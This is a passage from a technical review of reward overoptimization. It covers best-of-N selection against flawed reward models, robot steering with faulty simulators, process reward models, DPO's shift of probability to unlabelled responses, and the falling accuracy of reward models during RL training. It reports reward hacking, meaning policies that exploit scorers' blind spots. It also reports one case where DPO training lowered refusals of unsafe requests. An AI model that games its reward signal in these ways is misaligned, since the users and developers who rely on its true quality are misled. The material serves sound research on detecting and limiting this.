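Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are candidates for a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, the comparisons contain too little information for further search to raise the ceiling. Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the ceiling slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the part of the ceiling that depends on data by only 37%. The ceiling limits the best possible gain and the fits describe the height of the peak, so a developer cannot use either to predict how steeply true quality will fall beyond the peak.

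The gold scorer is itself a reward model. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer scored highest by one of the small scorers from 2022 was "A sponge" among 10 candidates (gold score 0.48), something about a tornado among 100 (−0.34), and something about a pothole among 30,000 (0.55). The gold scorer therefore rated the pothole answer above "A sponge". If the gold scorer and the small scorers share mistakes like this, the experiment counts some harm as improvement.

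### Sixty-five combinations of scorer and task

Gui and colleagues used public pools of responses whose answers a program can check, with 32 responses per prompt and about 500 prompts for each of five tasks: competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+) and instructions with verifiable requirements (IFEval). The responses came from four language models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Thirteen learned reward models scored the responses on each task, giving 65 combinations of reward model and task.

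For every combination, they compared the accuracy of the four top-scoring responses out of 32 (the top 12.5%) with that of the whole pool. The excess is negative when the top four are correct less often than the average response, which makes them worse than a random pick. This happened in six combinations, all on MBPP+ and none on the other four tasks.

| Scorer on MBPP+ | Accuracy on correct-incorrect pairs | Excess of the top four, in points | Best $N$ | Correctness lost by $N = 32$, in points |
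|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus-RM-7B shows a rise and then a fall that is clearly more than noise, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 10.0 points for the fall. For the bottom four scorers, going from one sample to two already lowers true quality. The best-of-two formula predicts this, because all four rank the correct answer higher in fewer than half of the correct-incorrect pairs.

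All six scorers that failed either barely distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones in these pools or score the incorrect ones higher. They include the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, so large scorers can fail too. No scorer here had the most worrying combination, which is high overall accuracy with poor programs in the top percentile of its scores.

Whether a scorer fails also depends on which model's responses it ranks. On MBPP+, the top four choices of Eurus-RM-7B were 13.0 points better than average among responses from Llama 3 8B, and 12.7 points worse among responses from Claude 3 Haiku. By $N = 32$, the loss from the peak was 1.1 points with Llama 3 8B and 17.8 with Claude 3 Haiku. For the other five scorers in the table, the difference from average also changes sign between policies. A developer who tested one of these scorers on only one model's programs could therefore draw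 the wrong conclusion about how well it ranks another's.

Incorrect programs that reached the top four were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, slightly more likely to parse and to define the requested function, and more likely to have explanatory prose around the code. They were less likely to contain examples or assertions. Gui and colleagues present these only as correlations, but they fit the idea that the scorers reward polish, which stops being informative when the competing programs are polished too.

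### Accuracy predicted the failures about as well as the tail did

If a wide search depends only on the top of the ranking, a statistic about the top should predict failures better than accuracy over all pairs. To test this, Gui and colleagues split each combination's prompts into two halves. They measured the excess of the top four on one half and, if it was negative, capped $N$ at the value that worked best there. They then checked whether the cap beat best-of-32 on the other half. Swapping the halves gives 130 tests, and the cap produced a statistically clear gain in nine of them, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA.

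They then used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well several statistics from the first half separated those nine tests from the rest. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher risk reading than a randomly chosen negative one. The tail statistic had an AUC of 0.983 and plain rank accuracy had 0.972. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.003 to 0.042, so the data don't show that the tail statistic is better. The spread of the top scores, which requires no labelled answers, had an AUC of 0.355, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance.

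For the budgets and scorers in this experiment, a developer who had measured accuracy on the relevant responses would have found nearly all the failures of best-of-N. The comparison is coarse because it has only nine positive cases, and a pool of 32 responses can't reveal a defect in the top 1% or 0.1%. A static benchmark measures accuracy on other responses, and the Eurus result shows how much that can matter.

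The cap itself raised correctness by 9.2 points in the six failing combinations and by 0.85 points on average over all 65. Soft selection, which chooses a candidate at random but makes higher-ranked ones more likely to be chosen, did about equally well.

### Larger pools of mathematics answers

Gui and colleagues ran a wider search, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 school-level word problems (GSM8K). Four reward models scored each answer with and without the question.

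With the question included, the scorers ordered 71% to 81% of pairs correctly, and correctness did not fall by a statistically clear amount in any of the eight runs. The largest drop from the peak was 0.7 points. On GSM8K, however, every scorer reached its best result with 12 to 24 candidates, so the remaining 230 or so did not improve it.

The one clear failure came from the Tulu 3 8B reward model on MATH-500 when it scored answers without the question. Performance peaked at $N = 4$ and had fallen 6.0 points by $N = 256$, with an interval of 3.2 to 8.8. Removing the question also changed the format, leaving the answer alone where the user's message normally goes. When the team restored the usual format, the loss shrank to 0.8 points with "[Question omitted]" in place of the question and 1.0 points with another problem's question there, both within noise. Missing information alone therefore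 doesn't explain the failure, and the unfamiliar format is an obvious candidate.

Yano and colleagues searched much wider still, scoring 10,000 responses per problem. The problems came from mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests, and the six reward models came from the top ranks of *RewardBench 2*. Even with these models, accuracy levelled off or declined at large $N$ in some settings. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect responses often varied more. In the paper's theory, this combination makes best-of-N improve at first and then deteriorate.

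The main exception to this pattern was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B. In the experiment with 256 answers, it was also the only one of the four scorers whose best result on MATH-500 with the question included came at $N = 256$. This scorer therefore tolerated a wide search in two independent experiments, and the explanation in terms of spread fits both.

When the search makes a single selection among complete answers, the two conditions from the theory are therefore the main ones that separate safe from harmful search. The first is that the reward model scores the correct answer higher in more than 50% of the policy's own correct-incorrect pairs. The second is that its scores spread no more widely for incorrect answers than for correct ones.

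The second condition is hard to check without labels. Yano and colleagues try to check it by fitting two overlapping normal distributions to the scores for each prompt. They assume that the distribution with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers, and they stop sampling once the distribution with the lower mean is wider and the predicted crossover has passed. With RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, the scorer that failed most often, this method beat plain best-of-N on the datasets where wide search did harm, and it also used less computation. But the assumption would be wrong for a scorer like Starling-7B on MBPP+, which tends to rank incorrect programs first, so the rule could stop too late or not at all.

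### Robots that select again every few steps

All these experiments make one selection per prompt, but a robot that uses best-of-N makes many in a row. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The policy proposes $N$ short movements, and a physics simulator predicts where each leads over the next five control steps. A scorer rates each prediction, weighting safety and progress on the task equally, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring movement. This cycle repeats up to 40 times in an episode.

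The team deliberately built errors into the scorer's simulator. In one condition they added random noise of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects, and in the other two they made the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly. They ran 60 simulated tasks ten times each, with $N$ up to 75.

| All 60 tasks | $N = 1$ | $N = 75$, accurate simulator | $N = 75$, faulty simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
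| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| Episodes with a safety violation | 10.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

On average, a faulty scorer with 75 candidates still did better than no selection. It kept about half of the gain in safe completion and a fifth of the reduction in violations. The declines that the paper's title refers to occurred in particular groups of tasks. On the hardest tasks near people, with an arm that responded too strongly in the simulator, safe completion fell from 82% at $N = 30$ to 70% at $N = 75$. When the task was to hand over a soda can, with noisy positions, completion fell from five attempts in ten to one in ten. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, so they show that harm is possible but not how common it is. The first decline appeared again, from 77% to 64%, when they raised the number of repetitions to 18.

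Single decisions give better evidence of a mechanism. The team took saved decisions from the noisy condition, discarded every movement that the scorer predicted to be unsafe, and picked the best of the rest. The chosen movement was actually unsafe 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. Part of this increase may come from 268 difficult decisions that drop out of the count with 5 candidates because none looked safe. The wider search found more movements that looked safe and productive but weren't, and no filter based on the scorer's own predictions can remove those.

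Soft selection, in which the robot chose at random among high-scoring movements instead of always taking the top one, helped here too. With an arm that responded too weakly, it raised safe completion at $N = 75$ from 48.7% to 53.0%. The gain was similar with an arm that responded too strongly, but only 1.3 points with noisy positions. No single degree of softness was best in every case.

Even with the accurate simulator, safe completion rose only to about 50%, a level it reached with five candidates. The simulator predicts the next five control steps perfectly, but a movement can look good for five steps and still not lead to safe completion.

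### Search over partial solutions

The same difficulty arises when a scorer guides a language model through a solution. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, such as a line of a derivation, whereas an ordinary reward model scores the finished response. In beam search, the policy proposes several next steps, the search keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions, and the policy continues from them. Tree search works similarly but can return to branches it left earlier.

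Selecting at every step can move the policy much further than selecting once among complete solutions. For a ten-step solution, picking the best of four candidates at each step generates about as much text as four complete solutions. Best-of-4 on complete solutions moves the policy by at most 0.64 nats. The divergences of successive steps add up, so step-by-step selection can reach 6.4 nats. Ordinary best-of-N would need about 1,600 complete solutions to move the policy that far.

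When a scorer selects each step, gains and errors both compound. If the policy makes a fatal mistake in 20% of steps, it finishes ten steps without one only 11% of the time. If selection reduces the rate to 5%, that figure rises to 60%. But if the scorer gives high scores to a certain kind of flawed step, one can be selected at any of the ten steps, and the later candidates all continue from that flaw. Unlike in ordinary best-of-N, the scorer is scoring continuations of text that it selected earlier.

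Process reward models have blind spots. In *Reward Under Attack* (2025), Bamba, Tiwari and colleagues altered the steps of worked solutions and found, according to Gui and colleagues, that fluent but corrupted steps can keep a high score.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared beam search with best-of-N on competition mathematics, using the same process reward model for both. Beam search did better when the budget was small, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up doing worse than best-of-N. Some of its solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

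The damage was mostly on easy problems. The policy usually solves these on its own, so selection can improve little and mainly creates more chances to pick a wrong answer that the scorer overrates. On harder problems, where good steps are rare enough to be worth searching for, beam search kept its lead over best-of-N, and on the hardest ones neither method achieved much. The same scorer and budget can therefore be safe on one problem and harmful on another, depending on how often the policy succeeds on its own.

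## How does DPO move a policy away from the responses it was trained on?

DPO changes the policy's weights using a list of labelled pairs. The updated policy may generate some responses unlike any in the list, so no human or scorer has evaluated anything similar. Best-of-N, by contrast, returns only responses that the scorer has already scored.

How DPO moves a policy away from its training responses depends largely on who wrote them. The developer can train on a fixed dataset, often of responses from other models, or have its own policy write the responses and a scorer label them. The second approach can be done once before training or in repeated rounds with the updated policy. Researchers usually call DPO "offline" if all the pairs exist before training starts, and "iterative" or "online" if new pairs are added during training.

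### From the penalised reward to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective as PPO. For a single prompt, we can merge its two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum $Z(x)$ gives a proper policy,

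$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy.

This policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one response's reward is 0.23 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows tenfold. If its reward is 1 higher, the ratio grows by a factor of about 22,000.

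Computing $\pi^*$ directly is hopeless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for a pair:

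$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss is the ordinary reward-model loss with the implicit reward as the score, so a developer can minimise it like any classification loss, without sampling from the policy.

In theory, DPO and PPO then lead to the same policy. This assumes that the comparisons determine the reward of every response the policy could give, but a preference dataset typically has only a few responses per prompt.

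### What one pair leaves undecided

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and a labeller has compared two of them. The reference policy gives the chosen and the rejected response a probability of 0.4 each, and the unlabelled one 0.2. Here are two policies that training with $\beta = 0.1$ might produce:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Unlabelled | DPO loss | Pairwise accuracy | KL from reference |
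|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | tie | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.585 | 100% | 0.36 nats |
| Policy B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.585 | 100% | 0.86 nats |

Both policies make the chosen response ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the difference between the implicit rewards is $0.1 \times \log 10 = 0.23$ and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.23) = 0.585$ for both. This calculation does not use the probability of the unlabelled response. Any policy of the form $(10t,\ t,\ 1-11t)$ therefore has the same loss, including policies that almost never give the chosen response.

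Policy A's implicit reward is 0.07 for the chosen response and −0.05 for the unlabelled one. For policy B, the values are −0.07 and 0.14. Policy B is thus the exact optimum for a reward function that ranks the unlabelled response first, and the single label is consistent with that function. Policy B is better than policy A if the unlabelled response is excellent, but if that response is nonsense, policy B produces nonsense 78% of the time.

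The DPO loss does not favour policy A for staying closer to the reference policy, because the KL penalty was part of the original objective and only the constant $\beta$ and the division by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ remain of it in the loss.

Training also continues after the ranking is right. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient for each pair carries a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. In the example, pairwise accuracy reaches 100% as soon as the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one. The weight starts at 0.50 and is still 0.44 when the chosen response is ten times as likely, and 0.20 when it is a million times as likely. The chosen response's probability can rise only from 0.4 to 1, a factor of 2.5, so nearly all of the later reduction in loss must come from making the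 rejected response less likely.

When the labels for a pair of responses are consistent, the DPO loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. When the labels conflict, the loss has a minimum, but more than one policy can reach it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, gives an example in which two responses each win one comparison against the other. A policy that splits its probability equally between them minimises the loss, but a policy that puts nearly all its probability on a third response can also minimise it. The paper proves more generally that, under conditions such as conflicting labels, infinitely many policies minimise the loss while giving probability to responses outside the data.

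Two alternatives to DPO, IPO and SLiC, can stop the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses from growing forever. IPO uses a squared loss with a fixed target for the gap, and SLiC uses a hinge loss, which is zero once the gap is wide enough. Like DPO, though, neither determines how the policy divides probability between labelled and unlabelled responses.

### Where the probability goes

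If the loss is the same for policies A and B, something else in training must determine which one results. Suppose first that the policy is a lookup table with a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each response. Each DPO update then raises the chosen response's logit, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, and leaves the third unchanged, so the chosen response's probability never falls. When the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one reach ten to one, the probabilities are 0.79, 0.08 and 0.13, which is nearly policy A.

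A language model uses the same weights for all responses, so training it on some responses also changes the probabilities of others. The model computes a hidden vector from the text so far, and the logit of each next token (a word or part of one) is the inner product of the hidden vector with that token's vector. Training the model to prefer token $w$ to token $l$ moves the hidden vector in the direction of $w$'s vector minus $l$'s, which changes the logits of all other tokens too.

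An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Let the first coordinate of each token's vector measure how affirmative the token is, with "No" at $(-2, 1)$, "Never" at $(-3, 0)$ and "Yes" at $(2, 1)$. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector along $(1, 1)$. For each unit of movement, the logit of "Never" falls by 3 and that of "No" falls by 1, so the gap between them widens as intended. But the logit of "Yes" rises by 3, because the two negative answers are so similar that they differ mainly in "No" being slightly less negative, and training on that difference moves the hidden vector in the affirmative direction.

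Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer in real models. They trained each of several small language models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and a single pair of one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. In all the cases they tabulate, the preferred answer's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 at some point in training.

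However, the chosen response's loss of probability is often harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as a lower-case "yes". Razin, Malladi and colleagues call the shift benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

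For longer responses they derived a measure of which pairs cause the shift. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden vectors at each token of the chosen response, and $H^-$ the same for the rejected one. Their score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

and it is high when the model represents the two responses similarly. To test it, they trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with each subset taken from a different part of the range of scores. The higher the scores, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell. With the lowest scores it rose. Counting how many edits separate the two texts was no use as a predictor, so the similarity that matters is in the model's internal representation rather than in the wording.

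Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues argue that some fall in the chosen responses' probability is a normal part of learning. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses before DPO starts, so these responses resemble the reference policy's own samples. The average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over samples from the reference policy equals $-\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is negative unless the two policies are identical. The chosen responses must then lose log-probability on average, whichever way the policy moves. The team found that the quality of the policy's summaries first improved and then declined as this fall grew.

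The argument is weaker for pairs that the policy itself wrote, because the average log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses together has to fall, but the average for the chosen responses alone can rise.

### Win rates rise, then fall

The same paper has the most systematic measurements of how DPO on a fixed dataset affects true quality. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$ to vary how far the policy could move from the reference policy (a smaller $\beta$ lets it move further). They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset, and took the policy's win rate as the true reward.

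As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose to a peak and then declined with all three losses. The 1-billion-parameter model reached the highest KL divergence for a given $\beta$, and its win rate began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's win rate declined less, and with IPO it declined little or not at all. Many of this model's runs with a weak KL constraint peaked after only a quarter of the data, and training on the rest made the policy worse.

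The PPO formula fits these curves well, but a quadratic in $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fits them with a similar error. The PPO formula's good fit therefore doesn't show that DPO degrades for the same reasons as PPO.

Length was one of the features the policies exaggerated. On the policies' own samples, response length accounted for more of the variation in the implicit reward when the model was small or the KL budget was tight. Adding a length correction to the loss changed the curves but didn't remove the decline, so length can't fully explain it.

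The team then checked whether a policy's win rate correlated with its accuracy as a scorer, measured by how often its implicit reward ranks a labelled pair correctly. They found little or no correlation with DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but it came entirely from model size, since larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, they found no correlation. The DPO loss predicted win rate no better than accuracy did.

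The three-response example shows how this can happen, because policies A and B have the same accuracy and loss. But the result concerns the policy's own implicit reward on the dataset's pairs, so it doesn't show that a separate reward model's accuracy is equally uninformative about a policy trained on that model's scores. The experiment also covers only one task and uses a language model's verdict to measure quality.

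### The implicit reward as a scorer for new responses

Developers sometimes use a DPO-trained policy to score responses, for example to label new ones for the next round of training. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the policy's implicit reward with an ordinary, explicit reward model trained on the same pairs, using three base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and three training datasets.

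On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward were almost equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments. Across the five settings with a distribution shift, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 points on average and by at most 7.

The team also tested changes in prompts and responses separately. For prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For responses, they kept the same kind of prompt but used responses written by Llama-3-8B before and after several rounds of DPO. The explicit reward model did better under both kinds of shift, a difference that a test on held-out pairs would not have shown.

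*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weakness of implicit reward models to their dependence on the probability of each individual token. Raising the probability of "yes" as the next word can lower the probability of "certainly", so a paraphrase of a good answer may lose reward when the good answer gains it. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden vector of the whole response, so training on one response also affects others with a similar meaning.

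One experiment trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four responses that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement. Both kinds of model learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so training had taught the implicit models to rank nearly all the paraphrases backwards.

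The results on real data were less extreme and didn't all go the same way. Here are the average accuracies of six base models, each trained on UltraFeedback in both ways:

| Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row shows that implicit rewards don't always do worse on new data. They did better when the subject changed and worse when only the wording changed. The first row differs from the result of Lin and colleagues, who found no gap on held-out pairs. This may be because the two teams used different base models. When Razin, Lin and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, both kinds of scorer were close to chance on chat and code, so implicit rewards don't reliably do better when the subject changes.

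The paper disproves a common explanation for weak implicit rewards, that a policy must learn the often harder skill of writing good answers in order to recognise them. The test task was to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is hard to do but easy to check. After training, the implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model, even though the policy never produced a valid route.

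A policy's implicit reward can be a perfect scorer even if the policy almost never produces a valid route. Suppose the reference policy produces a valid route once in a billion attempts. If training doubles the probability of every valid route and slightly lowers the probability of everything else, each valid route has a higher implicit reward than each invalid one, but the policy still produces a valid route only twice in a billion attempts.

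### Whether fresh samples remove the problem

The obvious remedy for a policy like B is to sample from it again. If we draw two responses, exactly one of them will be the unlabelled response 34% of the time, and a scorer can then compare the two. In real training, the responses that gain probability may have been so rare under the reference policy that no pair in the first round contained one. A second round does contain them, because the policy now favours them.

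Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often this happens. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own responses throughout, so even their offline runs used the policy's own samples, labelled once. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. For chat, a reward model picked the best and worst of several sampled responses to form each pair. They also ran GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

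| Training | New samples from the current policy | Math500, correct | AlpacaEval, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Only before training | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Math500 is a set of competition problems. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare answers to everyday instructions, here with a correction for length. For mathematics, a version of DPO that took new samples only every 100 updates reached 58.9%, so the policy didn't need to be sampled continuously.

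In the mathematics column, the program can check a new kind of answer as well as an old one, so most of the five-point gap between offline and online DPO plausibly comes from training on out-of-date responses rather than from errors in the labels. The 30-point gap on chat is less certain, because the reward model that labelled the pairs and the language model that judged the result may both give higher scores for some of the same superficial features.

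Training on a policy's own samples, labelled once, can also do harm that a fixed dataset avoids. Razin, Malladi and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per request, a judge model ranked refusals above compliance, and a small reward model broke ties. Because the models already refused most requests, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. As with "No" and "Never", the two responses in such a pair are so alike that training the policy to prefer one can make it more likely to produce a response unlike either.

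On the training requests, DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The falls on held-out requests were similar. Training instead on a fixed set of human-labelled responses from many models did not lower refusal rates. Keeping only the 5% of the models' own pairs with the lowest CHES scores also prevented the fall. Adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of chosen responses prevented it too, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

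This experiment had a single round, and later rounds might have repaired some of the damage by including more pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer. But the damage came from pairs in which both responses were acceptable, and a policy that keeps improving will write more and more of those.

A weak policy has a different difficulty, which is that its own samples may include nothing worth learning from. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models on UltraFeedback's existing responses or on the models' own, with the same reward model labelling both. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent:

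| Model | Start | Fixed data | Own samples | Fixed, then fixed | Fixed, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 |

Llama-3, which had already been trained extensively, gained three times as much from its own samples as from fixed data, and reached 44.5% after two rounds on its own samples. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, at first gained more than twice as much from fixed data as from its own samples. After training on the fixed data, it did better with its own samples. Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own samples in the first round, and also in the second round if the first had used fixed data.

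Sun and colleagues explain this by proposing that a policy needs varied responses in an early stage and good ones in a later stage. These stages fit the table, but Sun and colleagues also got the idea for them from it.

Training on fresh samples also depends on the scorer. In the three-response example, a scorer that ranks the unlabelled response low will push policy B back towards the chosen one. A scorer that overrates the unlabelled response will reinforce the mistake, and the next round of samples will contain even more responses like it. Fresh samples therefore replace a missing label with one that may be wrong, on the kind of response the scorer has seen least.

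Lin and colleagues measured how much the choice of scorer matters. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO on a fixed dataset, which raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two further rounds on the model's own samples raised it to 13.9% when an explicit reward model labelled the pairs, but only to 11.1% when the policy's implicit reward did. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that labels from a weaker language model work well for offline DPO, but warns that they may be a poor choice for iterative DPO unless the developer keeps updating the labelling model as the policy changes.

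### How well offline DPO does anyway

Offline DPO can still work well. In the original experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat PPO at summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with a much simpler training setup. Razin, Malladi and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many general-purpose chat models, which suggests that the shift to unlabelled responses is often benign there. A chat prompt usually has many good answers, so probability that leaves the chosen one can move to another good one. This is much less likely when a request calls for a refusal, because far fewer responses are acceptable.

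The declines in the summarisation experiments also followed a rise. A developer can keep most of the gain by using a larger $\beta$ or stopping early. Finding the peak requires judging the policy's own outputs, because neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy showed where the peak was.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also finds that iterative DPO consistently beats offline DPO, but it proposes a new offline method to avoid the expense of repeated generation and labelling. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's improvement on Math500 and 46% on AlpacaEval, using responses that the policy generated only once.

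## What happens to a scorer's accuracy while a policy is trained against it?

Researchers can track a fixed scorer's accuracy during reinforcement learning by sampling pairs of responses from the current policy at regular intervals and comparing the scorer's rankings with those of the true reward.

### Accuracy measured every 50 steps

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this while training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a stronger "gold" scorer as the true reward. The experiment had four steps:

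1. They fine-tuned a model on human-written summaries to get the reference policy.
2. They sampled two summaries of each post from it, and the gold scorer picked the better one. This gave about 116,000 pairs.
3. They trained a reward model of the same size as the policy on these pairs.
4. They trained the policy on the reward model's scores for 2,000 steps. Every 50 steps, they checked how often the reward model and the gold scorer ranked pairs of the current policy's summaries the same way.

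The reward model therefore started in the best possible position, ranking exactly the kind of summaries it had learned from.

The reward models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters had comparable accuracy at first, but the smaller one's accuracy fell much faster. The smaller model's accuracy averaged 52.9% over the whole run, barely better than guessing. Judged by the gold scorer, its policy's win rate against human-written summaries rose from 15.7% to a peak of 55.8%, then fell to 21.0%. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy's win rate rose from 25.2% to 63.6%.

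Ono and colleagues conclude that smaller reward models lose their accuracy faster, but of the two runs, the one with the larger reward model also had a larger policy, a different gold scorer (GPT-4.1 Nano instead of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model) and half the KL penalty. The weaker penalty can't explain the slower decline, since it lets the policy move further, but the other differences might. In another run, a 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained against a 1-billion-parameter reward model went from 46.4% to 87.3%, so a small reward model doesn't always lead to collapse.

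### High accuracy on a policy that has learned little

The training algorithm was a variant of GRPO, in which a summary's advantage is its score minus the average score of the eight summaries sampled for the same post. Training makes a summary more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the reward model gets the sign wrong, the update moves the summary's probability in the wrong direction. Ono and colleagues found that the share of wrong signs grew as ordinary training went on.

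The proposed remedy, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip each summary's sign. The smaller this change, the less weight the summary gets in the update. A setting $q$ controls the degree of caution. With $q = 0.4$, the method reverses the updates for the 40% of summaries whose signs are easiest to flip.

| Model, and training pairs for the reward model | Policy training | Average accuracy during training | Final win rate |
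|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, 116,000 pairs | Ordinary | 52.9% | 21.0% |
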